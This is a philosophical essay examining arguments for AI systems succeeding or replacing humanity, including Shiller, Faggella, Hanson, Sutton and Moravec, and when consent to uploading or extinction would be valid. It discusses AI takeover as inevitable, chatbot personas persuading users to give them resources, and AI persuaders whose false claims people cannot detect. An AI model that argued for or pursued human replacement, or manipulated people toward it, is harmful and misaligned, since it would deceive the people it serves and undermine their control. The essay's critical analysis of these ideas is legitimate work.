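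Another objection is that people could improve themselves and stay. Shiller replies that bodies are hard to repair, that many bad traits come from a complex mix of genes and environment, and that starting from scratch is probably easier. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and space, and farming already takes up a large part of the Earth's surface. This last point is much weaker if people can upload, because an uploaded person needs no farmland. Uploads might also be easier to improve than brains. People could then have much of what Shiller promises without stepping aside, and his argument would count against human bodies more than human minds.

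The third objection he considers is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical blissful creatures filled the planet. But artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and humans have done great damage to natural diversity. He suggests that a large artificial population could live on part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote about eradicating animals. He also doubts that it is fair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety. He allows that a token number of people could live on in small communities. This is a large concession, because his argument then supports a very small humanity about as well as it supports none.

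### Where the argument is weakest

The step from the prohibition to the duty is open to doubt. Suppose we owe it to future people that whoever exists should have a decent life, say at least 5 out of 10. Burning the fuel is then wrong because it leaves people at 4, but having human children who live at 5 is permissible, even if successors would have lived at 9. This rule applies no matter who exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't undermine it, and it gives nobody a duty to replace humanity. But it would let us squander resources so that future people lived at 5 when they could have lived at 8, and many would call that wrong too.

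The point about mixed policies shows that benefits must be able to make up for harms, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to produce those benefits. Compensation can make up for an injury, for example, but nobody thinks this is a reason to injure people and then compensate them.

It is also unclear what counts as a comparatively low cost. If 8 billion living people each lost 3 points of well-being to replacement, the total cost would be 24 billion points. If each generation of 8 billion successors were 4 points better off than humans would have been, the gain would be 32 billion points in one generation and 3.2 trillion in a hundred. Almost any cost is low compared with the total gain, so the condition would protect nobody. Shiller seems to mean something stricter, because he says that humanity would have to end in relative comfort. The principle then doesn't apply to people who mind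 being replaced a great deal, because the cost to them is high. But persuading them not to mind lowers that cost, so the argument becomes sounder as more people accept it.

Shiller regards attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. Yet people prefer their own children to strangers' children with better prospects, and few call that a prejudice. A person could want human descendants in the same way, without claiming that humans are worth more from an impartial point of view. Being natural doesn't justify the preference, because the urge to hurt opponents is natural too and people rightly resist it. Partiality to one's own kind also harms others when resources are scarce. But under ordinary morality, parents may, within limits, spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere, and a similar permission could entitle people to refuse replacement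 even if their successors would live better.

### Beings with stronger claims than ours

Conklin (2023), in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, considers beings that would be better off than people and whose interests would also count for more. She takes the term "superbeneficiary" from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, and uses it for a being whose interests exceed human ones in quality or quantity. An AI might feel pleasure more intensely than a human nervous system allows, live through more subjective time in each hour, or exist in many copies. These advantages multiply, so if an AI enjoyed each moment ten times as much as a person, ran a hundred times as fast and had a thousand copies, the copies together would have a million times as much pleasure per hour as one person.

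Conklin says that on a utilitarian view, which seeks the most pleasure no matter who feels it, people may well have a duty to create such beings and then to put those beings' interests first, and that human interests might hardly count. She thinks a Kantian, who bases duties on respect for rational agents, would probably find no duty to create them.

She argues against creating superbeneficiaries, borrowing from anti-natalism, the view that people should have fewer children or none. The mild version she relies on holds that humanity should reduce its numbers without coercion because climate change threatens its survival. She applies the same reasoning to artificial minds, which need rare earth metals, a great deal of energy and frequent new hardware, while people recycle even glass badly. An ever-growing population of superbeneficiaries would use up its materials and worsen a climate catastrophe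 that could destroy the machines it runs on. A stable population would also run out of materials, only more slowly, whereas a smaller humanity could live on renewable resources.

This contradicts Shiller's assumption that artificial beings would make better use of resources, and neither of them gives figures. Conklin describes present-day manufacturing, which much cleverer minds might improve, so her argument is a reason for caution now but not necessarily a permanent one. Her point about superbeneficiaries' claims matters more for consent. Many people think that beings who may never exist have no claims on us. Once superbeneficiaries existed, though, anyone who wanted to keep land or energy for human use would have to justify it to them, so it would be much easier to say no before anyone had built them.

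### Successors who deserve it

Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, puts more weight on the successor's worth than on duties to future generations. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes his definition of a "worthy successor": an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, run the government and determine the future of life. Faggella calls creating such a being the great and ultimately the only moral aim of AGI. He treats the details as an open question and discusses it with guests in a series of podcast interviews, of which *The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial* is the twenty-seventh.

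Faggella claims that succession would be good, provided the successor is worthy. The word "gladly" in his definition of a worthy successor adds a kind of consent, but only that of an imagined reader. The definition leaves unclear whether a successor is worthy if one enthusiast would gladly hand over the government to it and a billion other people would not. But an AI that merely defeats humanity doesn't meet the definition's high standard, so someone who accepts the definition has grounds to oppose many ways in which AI might take over.

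Torres calls Faggella, Shiller and others pro-extinctionists, and distinguishes terminal extinction, in which the human species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Torres accuses many successionists of using "humanity" to include whatever replaces us, so that they can claim to oppose extinction when they oppose only the final kind. The warning about the word is fair, but the charge of concealment doesn't fit Shiller, who says in his abstract that we should engineer our extinction.

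In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. They consider an artificial successor only as a safeguard, which could preserve and pass on what was valuable about humanity if something like climate change or an incurable virus brought it to the brink of extinction. People could agree to prepare such a successor without agreeing to die for its benefit.

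### Successors as children

It would be easier to make way for successors if they were family. Goertzel's phrase for future AGIs, "mind children", was also the title of a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares the machines of the time to newborns who still need their parents. He points out that people inherit culture as well as genes, and store more and more of it outside their bodies. He says that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will be able to develop without human biology, and our DNA will be "out of a job".

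The economist Robin Hanson goes further in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, arguing that AIs would literally be our descendants. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even different ones. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is anything that resembles an earlier thing, was partly caused by it, and tends to cause more things like itself. Children fit this definition, as do the copies of a computer virus and the novels that an earlier novel inspires. So do the pebbles that a kicked pebble sets rolling, though that lineage ends quickly. AIs are inheriting nearly everything they can from human culture, and their lineage could continue indefinitely.

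Hanson says that the descendants most worth indulging inherit the most from us, need our support, are likely to spread, and do the least harm to our other descendants. He thinks AI descendants are especially worth indulging, so succession would be acceptable and probably welcome. But human grandchildren are also our descendants, so an AI that displaced them would do badly on the last criterion. Hanson's argument does not involve consent.

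In comments on the essay, several readers objected that broadening a definition doesn't extend the feelings people attach to the narrow one. People love particular children, and they care about humanity because of shared experiences. That seems right, although feelings can change, and adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes. But Hanson infers what people should indulge from how evolved creatures behave, and this inference has the same gap as Goertzel's from attractors to values.

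In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they are not us and be horrified. Patel answered that people would still be very worried about handing power to a generation of Nazis, even though the Nazis were human. If kinship isn't enough to justify handing power to human heirs, it can't be enough for artificial ones either, and people would have to ask what the heirs valued.

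### Succession as fate

Sutton's main argument is that succession will happen anyway. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. The most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. So AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will take over, and he allows that this could go well or badly.

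Even if each of the four steps independently had a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance, which is some way short of inevitable. The step from intelligence to power is the weakest, since the most intelligent people are mostly not in charge. Sutton made a similar case at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that the panel agreed that technology often appears to follow an inevitable path, but that history contains unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can make a difference.

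Inevitability is a poor reason to consent. If refusing can't stop succession, it does the successors no harm, and people may as well say what they think. Sutton offers two further reasons to welcome the change. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He also takes the point of view of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars to planets to life, and is now producing intelligence that its makers understand and can redesign. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have been sick of the tsar and still have wanted to know what kind of change was on offer.

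Sutton holds that succession is inevitable and that people should be proud of it. Towards the end of the interview he added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this a very important point. This is difficult to reconcile with the four steps, because if nobody can prevent succession, it will be imposed on those who don't want it.

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected people to be comfortable while robots replaced them. He predicted that robots would surpass humans in mind and body in about fifty years and take nearly all the work. Voters would then tax the robot industries and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He called this the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Only humans would vote, and laws built into the companies' software would make them want to obey.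 Moravec had little objection to keeping superior minds in bondage if their makers designed them to enjoy it, but Sutton considers it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves.

In this picture, people's agreement counts for some decades, because they control the taxes and the laws, but it doesn't seem to count in the long run. *Mind Children* describes a future in which cultural change has swept the human race away and its artificial progeny have usurped its place. A passage apparently by Moravec, in a mailing-list message headed *Re: Moravec article available*, suggests this might not matter, because any lineage gradually gives up its heritage to meet short-term demands, and very different starting points lead to the same forms. On this argument, whether machines carry on our heritage alone or alongside copies of ourselves makes no ultimate difference. This resembles Goertzel's claim about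 universal attractors. Even if it is true, it gives people little reason to step aside, because the universe will reach the same end if they stay, and whether they stay makes a considerable difference to them in the meantime.

### Why the idea spreads

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, considers successionism false and dangerous, but *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mostly about why it might catch on whether or not it is true. He argues that most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, which is uncomfortable because they want to think of themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. A story in which the builders are heroes and the future is bright relieves all these discomforts. Kulveit expects such stories to emerge from existing ideas, including contempt for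 humanity, the fight against prejudice, love of children and belief in destiny.

Comforting beliefs can be true, and the belief that nothing could replace humanity is comforting too, so this doesn't refute the case for succession. But it makes agreement weaker evidence for that case. If billions of people came to favour succession just as it was becoming hard to avoid, relief would explain their agreement about as well as the quality of the arguments would.

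Kulveit also objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways around this are force and trickery. Consensual extinction would involve no force, but people could still be tricked into it. He notes that some personas of the chatbot ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without any obvious progress in moral philosophy.

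His best argument is that humanity should wait, because people could become much wiser, individually and together, and could still decide to hand over then. This has force even for someone who accepts all of Shiller's premises. If the successors' civilisation could last a million years, a delay of a thousand years would use up a tenth of one per cent of that time. The delay would be a real loss, since human lives in those years would be less good than the successors' could have been. But handing over too early to the wrong successors could lose everything, and there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

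### A reason to persuade

If Shiller is right and the time for humans to step aside has come, everyone has a moral reason to prefer artificial successors, and anyone who sees this has a reason to tell others. They can publish the argument, leave their money to the successors and choose not to have children, but they have no right to stop other people from having them. Similarly, people often have good reason to give more to charity, but this doesn't entitle their friends to take their money and donate it.

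States do compel some kinds of giving, however, and a government that accepted the argument might tax parents or pay people to stay childless. Conklin notes that official efforts to reduce births have gone badly, citing India's mass sterilisation programme in the 1970s and China's one-child policy. The right to reproductive autonomy that Shiller invokes would have to protect people from financial pressure as well as open force.

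If choice is only one good to be weighed against others, the gains from replacement will soon outweigh the right to refuse, because they grow with every generation of successors. Someone who treats choice as a constraint may only persuade, but if they believe that trillions of good lives depend on people agreeing, they will be tempted to play down doubts, such as whether the machines can feel anything.

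## When would a person's agreement be valid?

Under the individual-choice principle, a person's agreement is enough to dispose of their life, body and resources. Many people might agree if they were told that the machines certainly feel joy, but nobody knows whether the machines do, so agreement obtained that way hardly counts. Medical ethicists have worked out in great detail what does count, because doctors operate on people with their permission every day.

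The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes informed consent as consent given voluntarily by someone who is informed and has the capacity to decide. Many would add that the person must have had a decent alternative to saying yes. Consent also covers only what the person agreed to, as it was described to them. A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has agreed only to an examination for cancer.

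A refusal doesn't have to meet the same conditions as an agreement. If a patient turns down a safe and useful operation because he has misunderstood the facts, doctors still may not force it on him. So the ten hold-outs in their valley don't have to show anyone that they have thought it through.

Competence is the ability to make a particular decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* explains, so a person can be competent to make one decision and not another. Most adults can decide whether to have children. Deciding whether to upload is harder, because they have to follow at least the outline of a dispute about whether they would survive it. Ceding resources is simple at first, because anyone who can make a will can give away 5% of her savings. But once successors own most of the economy, a transfer may be so complicated that she can't tell what she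 is signing, even if her mind hasn't declined. She might therefore be competent to make the first transfer but not the fortieth. Children can't consent to any of this, which is a separate problem.

### Do the successors feel anything?

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must understand what she is authorising, as well as be competent and act voluntarily. Anyone who steps aside for happier minds therefore needs to know whether those minds can be happy. Anyone who uploads also needs to know whether the copy would feel anything, because if it feels nothing, she has no experiences to look forward to, whether or not the copy is her.

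Researchers have mostly studied large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots. Successor minds may not resemble LLMs, but people would probably start with the same methods when assessing them. *The state of AI consciousness research* explains the premise that researchers can gather evidence about which systems are conscious without first solving the puzzle of why consciousness exists. No theory of consciousness has won general acceptance, so Butlin and colleagues list properties that several theories associate with consciousness and check whether a system has each one.

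Derek Shiller, who made the case for artificial replacement, has since helped build a large model of this kind. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) combined 13 stances on consciousness, ranging from established scientific theories to the informal view that a thing is conscious if it seems like a person. They asked experts how likely the leading LLMs of 2024 were to have each of 206 properties, such as an internal representation of themselves. They gave every system the same starting probability of being conscious, one in six, and raised or lowered it according to the evidence. When they weighted the stances by how plausible experts found them, the final probability was 8% for the LLMs, 49% for chickens, 85% for humans and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

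Shiller and his colleagues warn against concluding that LLMs have an 8% chance of being conscious, because they chose the starting probability for illustration. They put more trust in their estimate of the evidence's strength. They found that the evidence was 0.43 times as likely if the LLMs were conscious as if they weren't. If that ratio is right, someone who started with a 50% probability of consciousness would end at about 30%, so the evidence counts against consciousness in those systems but isn't decisive.

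Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, ask which level of description consciousness depends on: behaviour, computation, the physical causes and effects inside the system, being a living organism, or the organism together with its surroundings. Their results for current LLMs run from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how much weight one gives each level and how one reads the evidence. They stress that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter and is not a measured range. A good upload would match the original person in behaviour and computation by design but have no metabolism, so anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living organism should expect it to feel nothing.

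Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that people can no longer dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AIs are conscious. This is compatible with both sets of results, but it is a much weaker claim than that these AIs are conscious.

Looking inside a model gives only limited evidence of whether it feels anything. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) discusses an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who searched inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, an LLM made by Anthropic, for information the model was ready to put into words. Scientists use the same criterion, reportability, to study consciousness in people, but a system might use and report information without feeling anything. Tests designed for brains can also go wrong when researchers apply them to machines. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) describes a test that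 looks for two distinct states in a system's responses. The human version, used unchanged on simulated data that varied by degrees, wrongly detected two states in 651 of 1,000 trials.

Asking the machines whether they feel anything isn't much more reliable. According to NDTV's *Why Google, Other Tech Giants Are Taking AI 'Feelings' Seriously*, an AI agent emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to say that it didn't know whether it experienced anything. A system that has learned from human writing could produce that sentence whether or not it had feelings.

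Even if the successors are conscious, they may not be joyful. Chandaria and his colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AIs might suffer, and that fast, copyable minds could suffer on an enormous scale. Anyone honestly seeking people's consent would have to tell them that nobody knows whether the successors feel anything, or whether they would enjoy it if they did.

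A consent form that admits nobody knows whether the successors would feel joy could still be enough for valid agreement. In medicine, patients can give informed consent to a drug whose side effects are unknown, as long as they are unknown because the research is at an early stage and nobody hides this. A person could therefore validly give her savings to successors knowing that they might not feel joy, but not if someone had told her that the science was settled.

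The wording of a consent form would need care too. SciTechDaily's *AI May Seem Human-Like, but That Doesn't Mean People Think It's Conscious* reports a study of nearly 1,100 people, who rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. When the researchers asked about "awareness" instead, the gap was much smaller. Describing the successors as "aware" might therefore be accurate and still lead people to think they had feelings.

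### Would the upload be the same person?

Uploading a person remains a distant prospect. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports an announcement that a company called Eon Systems had placed an emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual environment and observed several behaviours. Even if a person could be uploaded, asking the upload whether that person had survived wouldn't settle much. The upload would remember agreeing to the procedure and would sincerely report that it had gone well, even if the person who agreed to it was dead.

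On one view of personal identity, which goes back to John Locke, a person continues wherever her memories, character and intentions continue. An upload that preserved these would be the same person, so uploading would not kill her. But a computer could run two copies. Both would continue her mental life equally well, but they would be two people, so they couldn't both be her. Some defenders reply that she survives only if there is exactly one copy, which would make her survival depend on whether someone ran a second one.

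Other philosophers, such as Eric Olson, think a person is a human animal. A computer program isn't an animal, so a woman who uploads and gives up her body dies. She also dies if she is essentially her living brain. Anyone who holds either view should read the form as consent to her own death, after which a very similar being will keep her family company. If a person is a soul, as Richard Swinburne believes, no scan can show whether the soul will follow the data.

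Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters. He imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. Parfit thought the traveller has reason to care about his mental life continuing, whatever causes it, so the journey is about as good as ordinary survival even if the replica is strictly someone else. A person who agrees with Parfit can upload without first deciding whether she will survive. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about twice as many respondents called uploading death as called it survival.

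The person signing might reasonably treat uploading as a gamble. Suppose she expects 40 more years with a well-being of 5 out of 10 if she stays, for a total of 200 points, or 1,000 years at 9 if she uploads, for a total of 9,000. If she cares only about her own expected well-being, uploading is better as long as her chance of surviving it is above about 2.2%. So she could seriously doubt that the upload would be her and still rationally agree. But the longer the promised life, the smaller the chance she needs, so a persuader could overcome almost any doubt by promising a million years, and such promises are easy to make.

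### Lives nobody has tried

Even if she knew she would survive, she wouldn't know what it would be like. L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that a human can't understand it. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't learn in any other way, and change what they care about. Someone facing such a choice can't weigh it by imagining how she would feel. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what she would become.

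The testimony of happy uploads would have the same weakness as that of the vampires. Uploading might change people's standards as well as their lives, so they could be glad of something their earlier selves would have hated. Doctors may one day face a milder version of this problem, when reliable algorithms predict that a patient will be glad of a treatment she now refuses. Most people would probably still think she is entitled to refuse it.

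Paul's main real-life example is having a first child, so the childless route raises the problem too. People who decide against children don't know what having them would be like, but few people would call their choice invalid. Philosophers have defended consent to transformative experiences in two ways. Some say consent is valid if the person had a fair opportunity to understand the experience and nobody deceived her. Others say she must know how poorly she understands it and want to go ahead anyway. The second answer suits uploading better because it excludes people who are sure they know what uploading will be like.

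### No way back

A volunteer in a clinical trial may withdraw at any time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this right may be inalienable, like the right not to be a slave, so that nobody can sign it away. Uploading that destroys the body cannot be reversed. Ceding resources is easier to stop, since a person who regrets one transfer can refuse to make the next, but she cannot recover what she has already given away. People who have decided against children can change their minds for some years.

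People can validly consent to irreversible changes, as patients do when they agree to amputations, but irreversibility makes mistakes worse. Suppose one person in ten who uploads would want to return within a year. If they could return, each would lose at most a year of human life. If they couldn't, they would lose the rest of it. Consent generally needs to be more robust when a decision is riskier, more final and more controversial, and when it involves someone with a conflict of interest and no supervision. Uploading on a successor's advice could easily have all these features.

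### A real option to refuse

If a woman with a fatal disease can live only by uploading, her lack of alternatives doesn't by itself prevent her from consenting. Otherwise, nobody dying of an infection could consent to an unpleasant drug. One proposal is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away, as a robber does when he demands your money or your life. The offer to upload adds an option, so the woman's consent could be valid.

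A sick woman's agreement to upload would be much more doubtful if the successors had a cure for her disease and kept it from people who wouldn't upload. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a poor patient can get an expensive drug only by joining a risky trial. If they gave him the drug whether or not he took part, his decision to join would seem freer. Successors who wanted valid consent could likewise guarantee everyone food, medicine and a place to live, whatever each person decided.

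The order of the routes also matters. When a doctor asks her patient to join her study, he may fear that refusing will affect his care, and many ethicists think this can make his consent involuntary even if the doctor never meant to frighten him. People who had already ceded most of their resources would depend on the successors far more than a patient depends on a doctor. Their consent to upload would be more trustworthy if the successors asked for it before people ceded those resources. Relatives and neighbours who had already left could also add pressure.

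### Persuasion

A person can have every option open and still not choose freely, because of what someone has done to her mind. Rational persuasion gives her reasons that she can examine and reject. Manipulation gets around her judgement, for instance by approaching her in the week after a funeral. Someone can also shape her desires, so that good reasons for uploading start to appeal to her. Shaping desires isn't always wrong, since parents and teachers do it constantly. A rough test is whether the influence would still work if she knew exactly how it worked.

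*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of how persuasive AI can be. It reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

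The AIs changed people's minds more than any of these groups did. They moved opinion 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers, 5.9 further than the canvassers, 5.6 further than the tournament performers and 4.6 further than the debaters. When 43 of the debaters competed again after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

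The advantage seems to come from speed. The AIs replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AIs to human speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, the AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds at the median length of 14 minutes. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making false claims, and false claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as true claims were. This is worrying for informed consent, because someone could leave such a conversation feeling well informed and be badly wrong.

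Winning an argument about policy or raising 21 pence for charity is very far from persuading people to end their line. Participants gave up nothing by changing their opinion in a survey. They were paid volunteers, talking to strangers about matters that mostly wouldn't change their lives. When the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, they found that the AIs' average effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Nobody has tested what effect years of conversation with a trusted AI companion would have.

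The fading matters a great deal for irreversible decisions. An effect that mostly disappears within a year can't do much lasting harm to someone's opinion of a tax, but a person who uploads on the evening they are persuaded can't reconsider as a human. It would be sensible to require people who agree to upload to confirm their decision many months later, with no contact with the persuader in between.

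### Sour grapes

People can also come to want extinction without anyone trying to persuade them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, a want that adjusts, without the person noticing, to what she can get. He distinguishes it from deliberately trying to want less, as a Stoic might. If successors did all the important work better than people could, people might gradually stop caring about work, politics and the future of their families, and then find it easy to accept extinction.

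Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Adapted preferences tend to change back when the lost options return, while people who have learned something don't unlearn it. Successors could test for adaptation by giving people back real power and useful work for ten years, then seeing whether they still wanted to give up their human lives. The test would have to come before anyone uploaded, because uploading couldn't be undone.

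Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) starts from cases such as women in poor communities who eat less so that their male relatives can eat more. Khader doesn't think these women have lost the ability to choose. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with basic human flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up in better ones. Someone who uploads to escape hunger might fit this description, but someone with a good life who decides against children almost certainly doesn't, because people can flourish without children. Khader wants outsiders to improve the circumstances of people with inappropriately adaptive preferences and talk with them rather than overrule them.

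The concept of adaptive preferences can cast doubt on attachment to human life as well as on the wish to give it up. Humans have never been able to avoid ageing and death, and many say that death gives life its meaning. A successor trying to persuade them to accept extinction could argue that they believe this because they can't avoid dying, and it might be right.

### Who decides that people are wise enough?

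Smigrodzki modelled his rule, "Find rules that will be accepted", on Karl Popper's rule that scientists should look for conjectures with more empirical content than earlier ones. Goertzel pointed out that people can accept rules that are bad for them, just as scientists can misjudge theories, so he wanted the people accepting the rules to keep growing in knowledge and self-awareness. The persuasion experiments offer a little support for this condition, since the AIs' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

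It is much harder to say who should judge whether people have become wise enough. They can't judge themselves, because self-deluded people don't know that they are deluded. Goertzel saw no political institution capable of freeing humanity from its collective delusions. He thought an AGI might manage it, and guessed that one guided by Voluntary Joyous Growth would help people towards wisdom better than one that began with present human values. But on the scores used earlier, consensual succession beats continuation under that principle. Such an AGI could easily take people's agreement to extinction as a sign that they had become wise. It could make this mistake honestly, as people do when they take a friend's agreement with them as a sign of good sense.

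A successor that stands to gain from human extinction could make the case for it, but someone else should check whether the listener has understood, just as a careful patient gets a second opinion when a surgeon would earn money from the operation. The examiner could set the test before anyone made the case, and mark it without knowing which way each person was leaning. A second AI could argue for human survival. If people who refused kept failing the test and people who agreed kept passing, someone would need to investigate the test. These safeguards would be hard to apply once successors, or firms that profit from them, had built every mind able to act as examiner.

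### A standard nobody could meet

An extremely strict standard would avoid all these dangers, but nobody could meet it. If a person had to know from the inside what her new life would be like, understand personal identity and have formed her desires without anyone's influence, then nobody has ever validly married, emigrated or volunteered for a risky medical trial. If no agreement to upload could ever be valid, the individual-choice principle would amount to Human Preservationism. A woman dying of cancer would lose her only chance because she didn't understand personal identity, a problem philosophers haven't solved either.

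Decisions that people already accept are a better guide to whether an agreement to upload is valid. Doctors let a Jehovah's Witness refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, even if they think his beliefs are false. A society that respects his refusal can't consistently reject every agreement to upload just because uploading might be fatal and the agreement rests on a disputed belief. It can still set a stricter standard for agreeing to upload than for agreeing to give away 5% of one's savings.

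Even the strictest standard of consent would not apply if humanity died out because people chose not to have children. Consent gives other people permission to do something, and a couple who have no children aren't asking anyone to do anything to them. A government could punish people who lied to the couple about the successors, but it could hardly require the couple to pass a test before letting them remain childless.

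### When every condition is met

Any practical procedure for checking consent would make mistakes. If all 8 billion people applied to upload and it wrongly approved one in a million, 8,000 people would be uploaded without valid consent.

Imagine a woman of seventy who has studied the question for ten years. She knows that the successors may feel nothing and understands why some experts think so. She agrees with Parfit about survival and can explain why Olson doesn't. The successors have guaranteed her food, medicine and her house for life, whatever she decides, and she believes them with good reason. She has useful work and people who love her. She said yes five years ago, and after a year in which nobody tried to persuade her either way, she says yes again.

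If her agreement isn't valid, it is hard to think of an important agreement that is. Her friends might still believe she is making a terrible mistake and could tell her so, but they would have no more right to stop her than doctors have to force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness.

Suppose everyone alive has made the same decision as she did, with the same care. Her form allows the successors to copy her mind and dispose of her body. The other forms are identical except for the names, and none includes a question about whether humanity should end.

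## Do billions of separate agreements make a decision by humanity?

Suppose the woman of seventy learns, a week after signing, that the other 8 billion people have signed too. She might be horrified. She had spent ten years finding out what uploading would do to her, assuming that her nieces would go on living in the town where she grew up. Her agreement was as careful as anyone could ask, but nobody asked her about the end of humanity, so it doesn't show what she would have said about that.

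Every person could agree to her own exit without everyone agreeing that humanity should end, and the reverse is also possible. Someone may want to leave a world that stays full of people, or may think humanity should end but refuse to go herself. Consent covers only what a person agreed to, so 8 billion agreements to leave don't amount to an agreement to extinction. In the same way, depositors who each withdraw their savings haven't agreed that the bank should fail.

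### Three ways for everyone to leave

Simple arithmetic shows how much the two claims can differ. Let *p* be the share of other people who stay human, and suppose everyone has the same preferences.

In the tipping case, staying gives a person 10*p* points of well-being, where *p* is the share of humans who remain, and leaving gives 6. Human life gets worse as people leave because schools, hospitals and friendships need other people, while life among the successors doesn't depend on how many humans remain. If everyone stays, each person has 10 points and nobody wants to leave. Once more than 40% have left, staying gives less than 6 points, so the rest do better to leave too. Everyone ends up with 6 points, although they all preferred the world in which everyone stayed.

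Nobody with these preferences would leave a full world, so something else has to start the departures, such as a minority with different preferences. A rumour could also start them. Suppose a woman thinks that either everyone else will stay or everyone else will leave. Staying is worth 10 to her if they stay and nothing if they leave, so leaving is better for her unless she is at least 60% confident that they will stay.

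In the dilemma, staying is worth 10*p* and leaving is worth 10*p* + 2. People who leave still benefit from a living human world, perhaps because they like to visit it, and they get 2 more points from their new lives. Each person therefore gains by leaving, whatever the others do. When all have left, *p* is zero and each has 2 points instead of 10. Each departure lowers every other person's score by about a billionth of a point, which nobody would notice, but over 8 billion people the total loss is 10 points, five times what the leaver gains. Reliable news about other people's plans would prevent the tipping case but would make no difference in the dilemma, where a person would leave even if she knew that everyone else was staying.

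In the case of the shared wish, everyone sincerely prefers humanity to end. Staying might be worth 5*p* and leaving 9. Each person does better to leave whatever the others do, and everyone also prefers the world that results, so the separate choices match the collective preference.

| Case | Each person's score if all stay | Each person's score if all leave | Each person's favourite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
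| Tipping | 10 | 6 | Everyone stays (10) |
| Dilemma | 10 | 2 | She leaves and everyone else stays (12) |
| Shared wish | 5 | 9 | She leaves, whatever the others do (9) |

All three cases satisfy the individual-choice principle, which requires only that each person agrees to her own exit and that nobody forces her, so the principle can't be used to distinguish them. The conditions for valid consent help a little, because a woman who left on a false rumour was badly informed. But once 41% of people really have gone, a woman who hears about it is correctly informed, and she has good reason to follow them, because the successors can guarantee her food, medicine and a house but can't give her back her neighbours.

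### Does a series of fair steps keep the result fair?

A defender of the individual-choice principle could answer that there is no need to tell the cases apart. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he wrote that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He imagined a society that has divided its wealth in whatever way the reader thinks fair. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract for 25 cents from each ticket. A million people gladly pay to see him play, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Nozick asked how the new distribution could be unjust if the old one was fair and everybody moved from one to the other voluntarily. He added that people who didn't buy tickets still have what they had before.

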